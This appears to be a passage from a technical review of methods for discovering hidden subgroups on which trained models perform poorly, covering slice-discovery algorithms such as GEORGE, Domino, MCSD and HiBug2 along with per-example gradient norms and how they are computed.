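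| Task | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the list | Part of the group on the list | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary → Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% → 86.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% → 72.6% |
| Online comments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% → 69.3% |

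The list includes most of the worst group but also many other examples. Even for the birds, where it is most accurate, four out of five listed images belong to other groups. For the sentence pairs, the worst group is barely more common in the list than in the data as a whole, and the gain in worst-group accuracy was smallest. Average accuracy fell on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

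The benefit comes from the mix of groups on the list, and the particular examples hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced every listed bird photograph with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose how long the first round should last and how much extra weight the list should get. On the birds, first rounds of 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and shorter or longer ones did worse. The researchers chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on the faces, both lower than with ordinary training. A validation set of 119 labelled bird photographs was enough, but one half that size was not. Someone still has to suspect that the background matters before labelling the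 photographs by background.

### Embedding, clustering and describing

A list of errors mixes several groups with stray mistakes. Slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent groups on which a model does badly, tries to separate them. Most versions have three steps:

1. Embed the inputs, which means turning each one into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar numbers.
2. Cluster the embedded inputs, using the model's errors as well as their similarity.
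3. Describe each cluster, by having a person or a language model work out what its members share.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, an early method for finding hidden stratification. GEORGE clusters the examples in each class separately, using embeddings from the trained model's last internal layer. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, so GEORGE deliberately splits the data into too many clusters and then filters out the spurious ones.

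One test of GEORGE used photographs of skin lesions, on which the model's overall AUC was 0.956. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them very easy to classify. In 60% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one cluster and fewer than 7% in the other, although the training labels contained nothing about biopsies. The split is clinically useful because the model's AUC was only 0.872 on the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, but a developer who ran GEORGE once could have missed it.

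The clusters also give a rough estimate of worst-group accuracy. On the bird photographs, overall accuracy was 97.3%, accuracy on the worst cluster was 76.8%, and accuracy on the true worst group was 63.3%. The drop from overall accuracy to the worst cluster was therefore about 60% of the drop to the true worst group. It was smaller because the worst cluster also contained many easier images.

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes its embedding from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. It assigns an image to slice j with a probability proportional to

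P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × [P(label | slice j) × P(prediction | slice j)]^γ.

With γ = 0, the slices depend only on what the images look like. As γ grows, each slice increasingly consists of images with the same label and the same prediction, which groups errors of the same kind together. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so Domino can find phrases close to a slice.

Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, is a direct extension of CVaR. It gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

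Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, with the weights adding up to at most αn,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i in the embedding, and 0 otherwise. If λ is zero, the solution is the worst αn examples, exactly the set that CVaR averages. The second term rewards choosing examples that are neighbours, so a larger λ gives up some loss for a more coherent group.

On the road scenes, MCSD picked out night-time images for both pedestrians and traffic lights. The detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, was 53.8% on the pedestrian slice, compared with 71.4% overall. Among toxic online comments, the model recognised only 25.2% in the slice MCSD found, compared with 61.2% overall. Many comments in that slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, which apparently led the model to classify them as harmless.

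MCSD needs only one number per example, so a developer could replace each loss with how much it rose since the previous version of the model, and search for groups on which the model got worse. Yu and colleagues tested MCSD only for finding groups with high losses.

Automatic descriptions are the weakest part of this approach. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites an earlier test that produced the description "a photo of setup by banana". *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) found that Domino described a slice of misclassified female faces with the word "man". These descriptions come from a language or captioning model that had no part in the original prediction, so even a plausible one may not identify the cause of the error.

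### Tagging first and searching afterwards

Another approach is to describe every input before looking for failures. HiBug2 uses a GPT model that accepts both images and text to propose attributes, such as "background clutter", and the possible values of each, called tags. To find attributes that matter for the dataset, it shows the GPT model pairs of images and asks how they differ. It then tags every image and computes the tested model's performance for every combination of tags. The tags that define each group also describe it.

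The difficulty is the number of combinations. Choosing k attributes out of n, with up to m tags each, gives up to

(n choose k) × mᵏ

groups. For 20 attributes with 5 tags each, that is 142,500 groups of three tags and about 3 million groups of four. HiBug2 reduces the work by using the fact that adding a tag can never make a group larger. Once a group has fewer than 10 images, the search drops it along with everything inside it. For groups of four tags, this and related shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination separately.

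On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 weak groups for a standard 18-layer network and 499 for CLIP. The 18-layer network, for example, mistook empty-handed white teddy bears for polar bears. Many of the other groups may be noise. HiBug2 counts a group as weak if its accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the overall figure, even if the group has only 10 images. A model that is 80% accurate on every kind of image would score 60% or less on about 12% of random groups of 10. Chen and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups tested, a problem the previous section covers.

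Their experiment on repairing models is better evidence because it used new data. Adding 500 training images chosen from the weakest groups raised accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Some of the weak groups were therefore real, but more than half of the improvement would have come from extra data of any kind.

### How often the searches find known groups

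To compare search methods, researchers use datasets in which they already know the weak groups, and hide the labels from the search. The usual score is precision at 10. For each known group, the evaluator looks at the ten most typical members of every discovered slice and computes the share that belongs to the known group. The best-matching slice counts, and the score is the average over the known groups:

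precision at 10 = average over known groups i of [max over slices j of (members of i among the top ten of j) / 10].

Yu and colleagues used a public benchmark of 886 trained image classifiers, each with known weak slices. The slices come from misleading correlations, rare types of image, or wrong labels. The other methods in the table, PlaneSpot and Spotlight, are earlier slice discovery methods. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss in the model's embedding.

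| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare type | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD was clearly the best of the four, but when the failure came from a misleading correlation, fewer than half of the ten most typical images in its slice belonged to the weak group.

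CB-SLICE scores higher by relying on a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that, if altered, would most change the model's wrong predictions. It then clusters the misclassified examples by how strongly the model predicted those concepts. The table gives precision at 10 for one version of the concept bottleneck model.

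| Dataset | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 22% | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| Celebrity faces | 49% | 55% | 63% | 92% |
| Cats and dogs | 83% | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| Sums of two digits | 17% | 50% | 44% | 95% |

The older methods' scores vary a lot between datasets, so a developer can't rely on any one of them without knowing what kind of failure to expect. Precision at 10 can also overstate how well a method works. On the bird photographs, 72% of the top ten images in Domino's matching slices came from the known group, but the figure for the whole slices was 17%, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. A person who looks at ten images would get the right idea from either method, but someone who retrained on Domino's whole slice would mostly be adding images from outside the group.

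CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It clusters only misclassified images, which already contain a higher proportion of the weak groups. Its list of concepts also included the misleading clue in each dataset, such as the background of the bird photographs, so somebody had already labelled the attribute the search had to find.

Some of its discoveries were outside the known groups. For example, it found landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds because the model wrongly predicted "medium size"; about 94% of the birds with that label were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. Precision at 10 doesn't count such a finding, because it measures only how well a method recovers groups the evaluator already knew.

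### Discovered groups against hospital metadata

Real hospital data has no list of true groups to check a search against. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the performance gaps revealed by discovered groups with the gaps between groups in the metadata. They divided the images into 15 groups using a version of Domino that did not use the correct labels, so that it could also run on new patients.

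The first test used chest X-rays with two artificial marks added, both linked to the disease label. One mark served as known metadata, while the other, a hospital tag, stayed hidden. Comparing images by the known mark missed the larger performance gap that the hidden mark caused. Accuracy on the discovered groups was close to the true accuracy for the hidden mark.

In 22,281 unaltered chest X-rays that a model had checked for an enlarged heart, the search repeatedly found groups on which the model was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% for most groups. Dividing the same images by 20 attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low, and the groups the search found did not match these attributes. In unaltered photographs of skin lesions, the search found a group of 738 images with only 5% accuracy.

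The skin result is less alarming than it looks. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so at 5% accuracy the model must have classified nearly all of the 721 benign ones as malignant. The search groups images partly by the model's prediction, and when a disease is rare, a group of images the model flags as diseased may consist mostly of false positives. Metadata groups can't separate images this way, so discovered groups have an advantage when the two are compared by their largest gap.

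The experiment with the hidden mark is more convincing because the researchers knew the right answer. The chest X-ray result is good evidence that the standard metadata misses weak groups, but a radiologist would still have to look at those groups to find out what they have in common. These figures show only gaps, because Bissoto and colleagues tested one version of each model.

### Following each example through training

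A finished model's errors don't show how it arrived at them. Data-IQ uses the saved copies of a model to calculate two numbers for each example. If Pₑ is the probability that copy e gives to the example's label, and there are E copies, then

confidence = (1/E) · Σₑ Pₑ,

data uncertainty = (1/E) · Σₑ Pₑ(1 − Pₑ).

An example is easy if its confidence is high and its uncertainty is below the median. It is hard if both are low, which means the model consistently gave another answer a high probability. All other examples are ambiguous.

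An older method, Data Maps, instead measures how much Pₑ varies between copies. If an example stays at 0.5 throughout training, the variation is zero, so Data Maps doesn't count it as ambiguous, even though its data uncertainty is 0.25, the highest possible value. Seedat and colleagues found that data uncertainty ranked examples more consistently across different types of model, which suggests that it measures a property of the data and depends less on the choice of model.

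Ambiguous patients often had similar features in their medical records but different outcomes. On a fetal health dataset, the model scored 0.575 on ambiguous cases and 0.970 on the rest. A new measurement might resolve such cases, but more data of the same kind can't.

This also explains why methods developed on images can fail on medical tables. Seedat and colleagues tried GEORGE and Just Train Twice on four medical datasets, and both lowered the overall score on three of them. On prostate cancer records, the score fell from 0.837 to 0.565 with GEORGE and to 0.723 with Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice works when errors come from a misleading clue, but if the recorded features can't predict the outcomes, giving the misclassified examples extra weight mostly makes the model fit noise.

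Data-IQ can't detect when a model gets worse on an example, because its two averages ignore the order of the copies. An example the model learns, with probability rising from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, gets the same confidence (0.5) and uncertainty (0.19) as one it forgets, with probability falling from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2.

Clustering examples by their full loss curves preserves the order of the losses over training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden improvements that a smooth average conceals. If many skills improve abruptly but at different times, the total loss can seem to decline gradually. They trained a small language model to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. Clustering these curves separated the digits by position, but not by whether they required carrying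 a one, because the loss curves for digits with a carry were too similar to the others.

To find the carrying skill, they split each example's loss change into parts. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), picks a set of directions in parameter space along which the average loss curves strongly. For example x and direction b, the main part of the change is

(gradient of x's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b),

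plus a smaller correction for curvature. Adding these up over training gives each example a separate curve for each direction, and the researchers clustered the curves one direction at a time. Unlike the other methods in this section, POLCA needs per-example gradients, to which the next two sections turn.

| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carrying digits in any cluster | Clusters with a sudden change after the average had levelled off |
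|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 51.4% | 0% |
| POLCA curves | 97.3% | 35.5% |

On English Wikipedia text, POLCA found clusters that matched grammatical patterns, some with opposite changes in loss. One such pair was noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar phrases that do something else, such as list items. Along one direction, the loss rose on one group while it fell on the other, though the falls were generally larger.

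The experiments were designed to find learning, so they are only indirectly relevant to harm. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed every example whose loss had risen along it, which in the arithmetic task was nearly half of the examples on average. Anyone looking for groups that got worse would want to keep those examples. The method has also run only on models with up to 40 million parameters, and it needs frequently saved copies of the model and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

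### The cost of checking every group

All these searches can miss a group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proved that checking every group in a rich class is as hard as the problem of weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives a class of rules and examples with yes-or-no labels. If any rule in the class predicts the labels better than chance, the algorithm must find one that does at least slightly better than chance, whatever process produced the labels.

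To see the connection, let the label be whether the model was wrong on an example, and let a rule be a definition of a group. For any group,

group's share of the data × (group's error rate − overall error rate) = covariance between membership and error.

Membership in a sizeable group with an unusually high error rate predicts the model's errors, so searching for such a group amounts to learning to predict them. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do this for every dataset, even when the groups are fairly simple, such as those defined by a weighted sum of attributes passing a threshold.

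The result assumes that the class of groups is rich, that the data may be as difficult as possible, and that the search must always succeed in a reasonable time. HiBug2 avoids the first assumption by considering only groups that combine at most three tags and have at least ten members, so a computer can check them all. It therefore misses weaknesses that involve more than three tags or an attribute nobody tagged.

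Clustering methods are not guaranteed to succeed, and they assume that the members of a weak group lie near one another in the embedding. Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A network computes its prediction from the features in its last internal layer, so if two groups in the same class had identically distributed features, the model would be equally accurate on both. If accuracy is instead 95% on one group and 55% on the other, the region of feature space where the model is right must contain 95% of the first group and only 55% of the second.

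The two groups are therefore at least partly separable, and the larger the accuracy gap, the more separable they must be. A clustering algorithm may still miss the boundary, particularly if one group makes up only 1% of the data. The argument also holds only if the labels are correct, since two groups with identical features can have different measured error rates if one has more wrong labels. So a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model performs well on every group.

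### The impossibility of treating every group alike

A 2021 impossibility result shows that no non-trivial classifier can be unbiased across all unknown groups, however much computing power the auditor has. If bias means a difference in how often groups receive a positive prediction, then any classifier that gives some people a positive prediction and others a negative one is biased between those two groups, because their rates are 100% and 0%.

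If a model is 95% accurate on a test set, the 5% of examples it gets wrong form a group on which its accuracy is 0%. CVaR at α = 5% similarly measures the average loss on the 5% of examples with the highest loss, so a high value alone doesn't show that the model performs badly on any recognisable group.

The result depends on counting every subset as a group, including subsets defined by the model's own mistakes. Slice discovery is feasible because it looks only for groups that are large enough to measure and whose members share a property other than the model's error. A developer can test for such a property by finding groups in one set of data and measuring the model's accuracy on new inputs that fit the same description. Bissoto and colleagues did this by forming groups from validation images and assigning separate test images to them without using the test labels. If a group consists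 only of chance errors, the model's accuracy on the new images should be close to its average, whereas a weakness on images taken at night or of patients without a chest drain should appear again.

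## The size and variability of per-example gradients

Most searches for unlabelled groups start from each example's loss or the model's predictions. Developers can also rank examples by the length of their gradients, or track that length during training. Gradient length is related to loss because changing the parameters can usually improve the model a lot on an example it gets wrong.

### What makes a gradient long

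A classifier gives each class k a score and then turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. Let yₖ be 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. With cross-entropy loss, the per-example gradient is

gᵢ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · (gradient of the score for class k).

The first factor is the model's error on the class, and the second is how strongly the score responds to the parameters. The gradient is large when either factor is large enough. Saturation, described earlier, happens when the model's confidence in the label pushes the first factor towards zero.

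In the 1% group example, the probability of the target fell from 61% to 13.5%. With two classes, the length of the error vector p − y rises from 0.55 to 1.22. A rise in an example's gradient norm is therefore a sign that the model has got worse on it, but not proof, because the second factor also changes during training. The loss also rises there and takes less computation, so a developer who only wants to know which examples the model gets wrong doesn't need gradients.

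### GraNd and EL2N

Gradient norms also limit how much one example can affect the others. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used this to decide which training examples a developer could delete without making the model less accurate. Their gradient norm score, GraNd, is

GraNd(x, y) = E |g(x, y)|,

where E is the average over several training runs, all measured at the same point in training. Leaving example j out of a small training step changes the step's effect on the loss of example i by at most about η · |gᵢ| · |gⱼ|. An example with a short gradient therefore can't do much to any other example. An example with a long gradient may not do much either, because its gradient may cancel against others.

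The error-vector score, EL2N, leaves out the second factor:

EL2N(x, y) = E |p − y|.

The EL2N score runs from 0 to about 1.41 and needs only the model's predictions. It approximates GraNd, up to a constant, if the gradients of the class scores are roughly perpendicular and about equally long for all examples. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation becomes good after a few epochs.

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" averaged each image's scores over ten runs and then trained new networks on only the highest-scoring images. With EL2N scores from early in training, deleting half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy, and deleting a quarter of CIFAR-100 reduced it by at most about 1%. Scores from a single network worked less well, so a developer who monitors one training run should expect a noisier ranking.

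Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers deleted most of the data. They suspect that keeping only the hardest examples can remove a whole subpopulation from the training set. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when 10% of the labels were random. The highest-scoring images tended to be unrepresentative of their class, show odd angles or have doubtful labels. A later section covers the confusion of rare and mislabelled examples.

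### Gradient norms before training

The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked at initialization, before any training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with two codebases. Deleting images by their GraNd score at initialization was no better than deleting them at random, and in one codebase it was worse. The results for GraNd and EL2N scores from later in training did reproduce.

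The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library that loaded the saved networks. When the researchers asked for the copy from step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest copy instead. The scores "at initialization" therefore came from networks that had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have corrected their paper.

Kirsch also worked out what the score measures in an untrained network. For a simple linear classifier, the gradient norm is

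|g| = |p − y| · |x|,

where |x| is the length of the list of pixel values. An untrained network with ten classes gives each one a probability of roughly 10%, so |p − y| is about 0.95 for every image. Only |x| still varies, and in Kirsch's experiments the scores did correlate strongly with it. At the very start of training, a group can therefore have long gradients just because its photographs have larger pixel values.

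### One example across checkpoints

A method from the same period follows each example through training. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, wanted to give human auditors a short list of difficult images. Their score, VoG, uses input gradients, which show how the score for a class would change if each pixel changed. These are different from the per-example gradients in the rest of this section, which concern the loss and the parameters. For K saved copies of a model, the steps are:

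1. For each copy t, compute the gradient Sₜ of the class score with respect to every pixel, averaged over the colour channels.
2. For each pixel, compute the spread of these gradients around their mean μ across the copies: √[(1/K) · Σₜ (Sₜ − μ)²].
3. Average the spread over all pixels.
4. Subtract the mean for the image's class and divide by the class's standard deviation.

The square root in the second step makes the VoG score a standard deviation, despite its name. Because of the fourth step, VoG finds only images that are unusual for their class, so it can't show that a model does badly on a whole class.

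On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the 10% of test images with the highest variance of gradients (VoG) had the highest error rate. Low-scoring images tended to show one object against a plain background, while high-scoring ones had clutter or unusual viewpoints. Three saved checkpoints of the model were enough for a stable ranking, and the method also worked with the predicted class instead of the true label.

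The meaning of a high VoG score depends on the stage of training. Images with high VoG had the highest error rates when the score was computed from copies of the network from the last three epochs, but they had lower error rates than other images when it was computed from the first three. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the early result to the network learning the easy images first.

They also tested whether VoG is sensitive to wrong labels, by shuffling 20% of the training labels. The average score differed between images with shuffled and unshuffled labels (p < 0.001). With 50,000 images, however, even a tiny difference can reach that level, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could pick out the mislabelled ones. VoG was more clearly useful for detecting corrupted images of digits. Its AUC averaged 0.85 over 15 kinds of corruption, higher than that of seven of the nine methods in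 the comparison.

Like Data-IQ, VoG ignores the order of the model's saved copies, so it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse on an example. Comparing each example's loss or gradient norm between an earlier and a later copy would preserve the order.

### Variance across the examples in a batch

In research on training methods, "gradient variance" usually means how much the gradients of different examples differ at a single moment. If g is the average gradient of n examples, this variance is

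V = (1/n) · Σᵢ |gᵢ − g|² = (mean of |gᵢ|²) − |g|².

It splits into a part within groups and a part between them. For groups with shares pₖ, group gradients bₖ and internal variances Vₖ,

V = Σₖ pₖVₖ + Σₖ pₖ|bₖ − g|².

In the earlier cancellation example, where a 1% group's gradient of length 9.9 offsets a majority gradient of length 0.1, the between-group part is 0.99.

Small groups can also look distinctive by chance. The squared distance between the mean gradient of m randomly chosen examples and the overall mean is about V/m, which is large when m is small. A developer should therefore compare a group with random groups of the same size, as in the *PRIME* experiments.

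*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to speed up the fine-tuning of language models. Random mini-batches contain too many examples from some groups and too few from others, which adds the between-group part to the noise in each step. That part disappears if the groups are the same size and every mini-batch takes the same number of examples from each. If the groups differ in size, taking equal numbers may not reduce the total noise.

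The method clusters examples by an approximation of their gradients, samples equally from the clusters, and then weights each cluster by its original size. Combined with deleting redundant examples, this cut training time by up to 69.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. But it does little to protect a small group, because the weights make each cluster's influence on the average gradient steadier without increasing it. By default, the method also uses only as many clusters as there are processors, so a group with 0.1% of the data would probably share a cluster with many other examples.

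Clustering that aims to reduce noise may break up small groups. In *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) looked for the clusters that make a mini-batch's average gradient as precise as possible. In the best solution, large clusters tend to be tight and small ones tend to contain scattered examples, the opposite of what is needed to find a small, coherent group.

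They also found that variance doesn't always fall as a model improves. It fell during training on handwritten digits but rose on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Roulet and Agarwala later found that in a language model with 151 million parameters, the variance across examples was larger than the squared average gradient early in training, and the gap widened as training continued. A rise in total variance is therefore weak evidence that a group is being harmed.

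### Summaries that reveal a small group

Suppose a group makes up 100 of a dataset's 100,000 examples, or 0.1%. The table compares three cases: all gradients have length 1, a single example has a gradient of length 10, or every example in the group has one of length 10.

| Summary of the gradient norms | All at 1 | One example at 10 | Whole group at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.009 |
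| Mean square | 1.000 | 1.001 | 1.099 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.95th percentile | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the total squared norm in the top 0.1% of examples | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the examples and its gradients are ten times as long as the rest. The group raises the mean squared gradient norm by only about 10%, which variation between mini-batches can easily hide. If the other examples' squared norms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, their average over a mini-batch of 64 varies by about 0.25 from one step to the next. About 94% of these mini-batches contain no member of the group. Averaging over thousands of steps would eventually reveal the increase if nothing else changed, but gradient norms also drift during normal training.

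The same group fills the top 0.1% of the distribution, so the 99.95th percentile shows it clearly, but the 99th doesn't show it at all. In general, a quantile must be above 1 − p to show a group with share p at the top of the distribution.

The maximum is the right summary for a single rare input, but one corrupted file can raise it as much as a hundred patients can. The share of the total helps distinguish these cases because it rises from 0.1% to 9.1% for the group but only to 0.2% for the single example. A developer who suspects a concentrated failure should record all three measures and not rely on the mean to detect it.

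A mini-batch of 64 is too small to have a meaningful 99.95th percentile. Saving a copy of the model and computing the norms on a fixed set of examples works better. Storing 100,000 norms takes less than half a megabyte. If the developer also stores which example each norm belongs to, somebody can check whether the 100 examples with the largest norms have anything in common. In real data, these will also include mislabelled and ambiguous examples.

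These summaries describe the model's current state, so they are better at detecting gaps between groups than at detecting that a group has gotten worse. If a group's gradient norms rise from 0.1 to 1 while all other examples' norms stay at 1, the upper quantiles don't change. But ranking examples by how much their norms have increased since an earlier checkpoint would put that group first.

### Computing per-example gradients

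The simplest way to get per-example gradients is to process the examples one at a time, which is slow because modern hardware is most efficient when it handles many together. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, found a shortcut for developers who need only the norms. A standard layer multiplies its input s by a matrix of weights, and backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, finds the gradient r of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one example, the gradient of the weights consists of all the products sᵢrⱼ, so

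squared norm = Σᵢⱼ (sᵢrⱼ)² = |s|² · |r|².

For instance, if s = (3, 4) and r = (1, 2), the products are 3, 6, 4 and 8. Their squares add up to 125, which is 25 × 5. The software has already computed s and r for every example. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it therefore needs to square only 2,000 numbers per example instead of a million.

The shortcut doesn't work directly for language models, where each example is a sequence of tokens and its gradient is a sum of per-token terms that can reinforce or cancel each other. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, instead build each example's gradient for one layer, record its norm, and then add the gradients together for the ordinary training step. The extra arithmetic doesn't depend on sequence length, but the method has to move a large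 array in and out of memory, which is slow for large models with short sequences.

Roulet and Agarwala's method from 2025 is more general. Software for automatic differentiation represents a gradient computation as a graph of operations. Roulet and Agarwala edit the graph so that it applies a function φ to each example's gradient just before the final sum. The software then returns

(1/B) · Σᵢ φ(gᵢ)

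instead of the average gradient. If φ squares every entry, a standard layer with one input vector per example can do this almost for free, by squaring its inputs and errors before multiplying them.

For transformers, they mostly used a simpler method that computes the gradients of all examples in parallel. In their test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this took about 17% more computing time. Peak memory hardly changed because the sequences were long enough. With B examples, L tokens per example and layers of width D, the intermediate results for one layer take B × L × D numbers and the per-example gradients take B × D², so the gradients need no more memory than the intermediate results as long as L is at least D. On simple fully connected networks, editing the graph could be about ten times as fast as the parallel method when mini-batches were larger than 256.

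The statistic they computed is unsuitable for detecting concentrated failures. Summing the mean squared gradients over all parameters gives the mean squared norm, which rises by only 10% in the example above. To find a small group, the software must keep a separate gradient norm for each example, computed across all layers.

Some networks don't have well-defined per-example gradients. Batch normalization, a common component of image models, rescales each example's signals using the other examples in the mini-batch, so the loss on one example depends on the others. For other networks, PyTorch's *An Efficient Way to Compute Per Sample Gradients* describes a function in that widely used library that computes per-example gradients without rewriting the model.

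An approximation may be enough for ranking examples. Kim and colleagues avoid backpropagation and use only one forward pass per example. For each token, they multiply the last layer's output by the correct token's probability minus 1, then average over the tokens. They scale the results to length 1 before clustering, so using the lengths would require skipping that step.

### What training dashboards record

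According to Gray and colleagues, developers who inspect gradients during training usually look only at the norm of the mini-batch gradient. This norm is even less sensitive to a small group than the mean squared norm. In the case with 100,000 examples, the group can contribute at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average gradient. If the other gradients mostly cancel and leave an average of length 0.1, adding the group's 0.01 at right angles raises the norm only to 0.1005.

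Some developers also record the gradient noise scale, which in its usual simplified form is

noise scale = V / |g|².

The gradient noise scale helps practitioners choose the mini-batch size, since larger mini-batches help more when the gradients are noisy. Gray and colleagues showed that per-example gradient norms give the most precise estimate of this scale. They also found that the noise scale of the normalization layers, which hold few of the parameters, closely tracks that of the whole model. They could measure the noise scale in these layers without slowing down training, and using it to adjust the mini-batch size cut the training time of a 111-million-parameter language model by 18%.

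The noise scale is built from averages, so it has the same weakness as the mean squared norm. The agreement between layers also concerns only these averages. A developer who wants to save compute by ranking individual examples with the norms from the normalization layers would first have to check that the full norms give a similar ranking.

*COCKPIT*, a more detailed debugging tool from 2021, can draw a histogram of the entries of all the per-example gradients in a mini-batch. A long tail in the histogram shows that some entries are extreme, but not whether they come from one example or several. The tool can also use the loss on each example, which a conventional training loop doesn't record even though it takes little computation. In PyTorch, keeping these losses takes about two extra lines of code.

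## The direction of per-example gradients

The direction of per-example gradients can sometimes distinguish a small group from scattered mislabelled examples. Both may have large gradients, so norms can't separate them, but examples that need the same parameter change have gradients that point the same way. Direction also depends less on irrelevant differences between examples. *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, compares gradients by cosine similarity because their norms vary with the length of the text.

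### Agreement with the mean gradient

By the first-order condition from earlier, a small training step raises the loss on an example if that example's gradient has a negative inner product, and therefore a negative cosine, with the mean gradient.

In *GradTail*, Chen, Casser and colleagues (2022) proposed that this cosine also indicates why an example is difficult. They call an example "rare" if the model could learn it from more data of the same kind, and "hard" if its difficulty comes from noise that more data can't remove. If an example's gradient is at right angles to the mean gradient, a small step that lowers the loss on that example leaves the average loss unchanged, so more examples like it would help the model without making it worse on average. If the gradient opposes the mean, learning the example raises the average loss, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the example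 is noisy or incompatible with the model. Their training method gives the most extra weight to examples with a cosine near zero.

Wrong labels produce gradients that oppose those of correctly labelled examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. For most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels, the mean gradients of the mislabelled and clean images had a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer. The survey *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes a method that flags examples as probably mislabelled when their gradients have a low or negative cosine similarity with the mean gradient.

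The reverse inference, from an opposing gradient to a wrong label, is much weaker, because every example that the current step harms has an opposing gradient, even if its label is correct. A developer who dismissed these examples as noise would also dismiss the group that training was harming.

### A test in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two features per point. The common class had 10,000 points centered on the origin, with variance 1 in each direction. The uncommon class had 400 points centered on (2.2, 2.2), with variance 0.5. They trained a network with five hidden units to distinguish the classes. They called a point rare if its cosine over the training run was between −0.07 and 0.07, hard if the cosine was lower, and common if it was higher.

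Most examples from the uncommon class were labeled hard. The points labeled rare came from both classes and lay on either side of the ideal boundary between them, so "rare" here meant useful for placing the boundary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the usual meaning.

Most points in the uncommon class are not hard to classify. At the centre of that class, they outnumber the common points by about ten to one. A classifier that chose the more likely class at each location would get about 80% of the uncommon points right without any extra data. Their gradients opposed the mean because 96% of the points belonged to the other class, and any move of the boundary towards the common class misclassifies some common points.

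In a second dataset, the researchers moved the uncommon class so far into the common one that common points outnumbered uncommon ones everywhere. All the uncommon points were again classed as hard, this time with good reason, since a classifier that maximises overall accuracy must misclassify them. So a negative cosine can't distinguish a minority the model could learn from one it couldn't.

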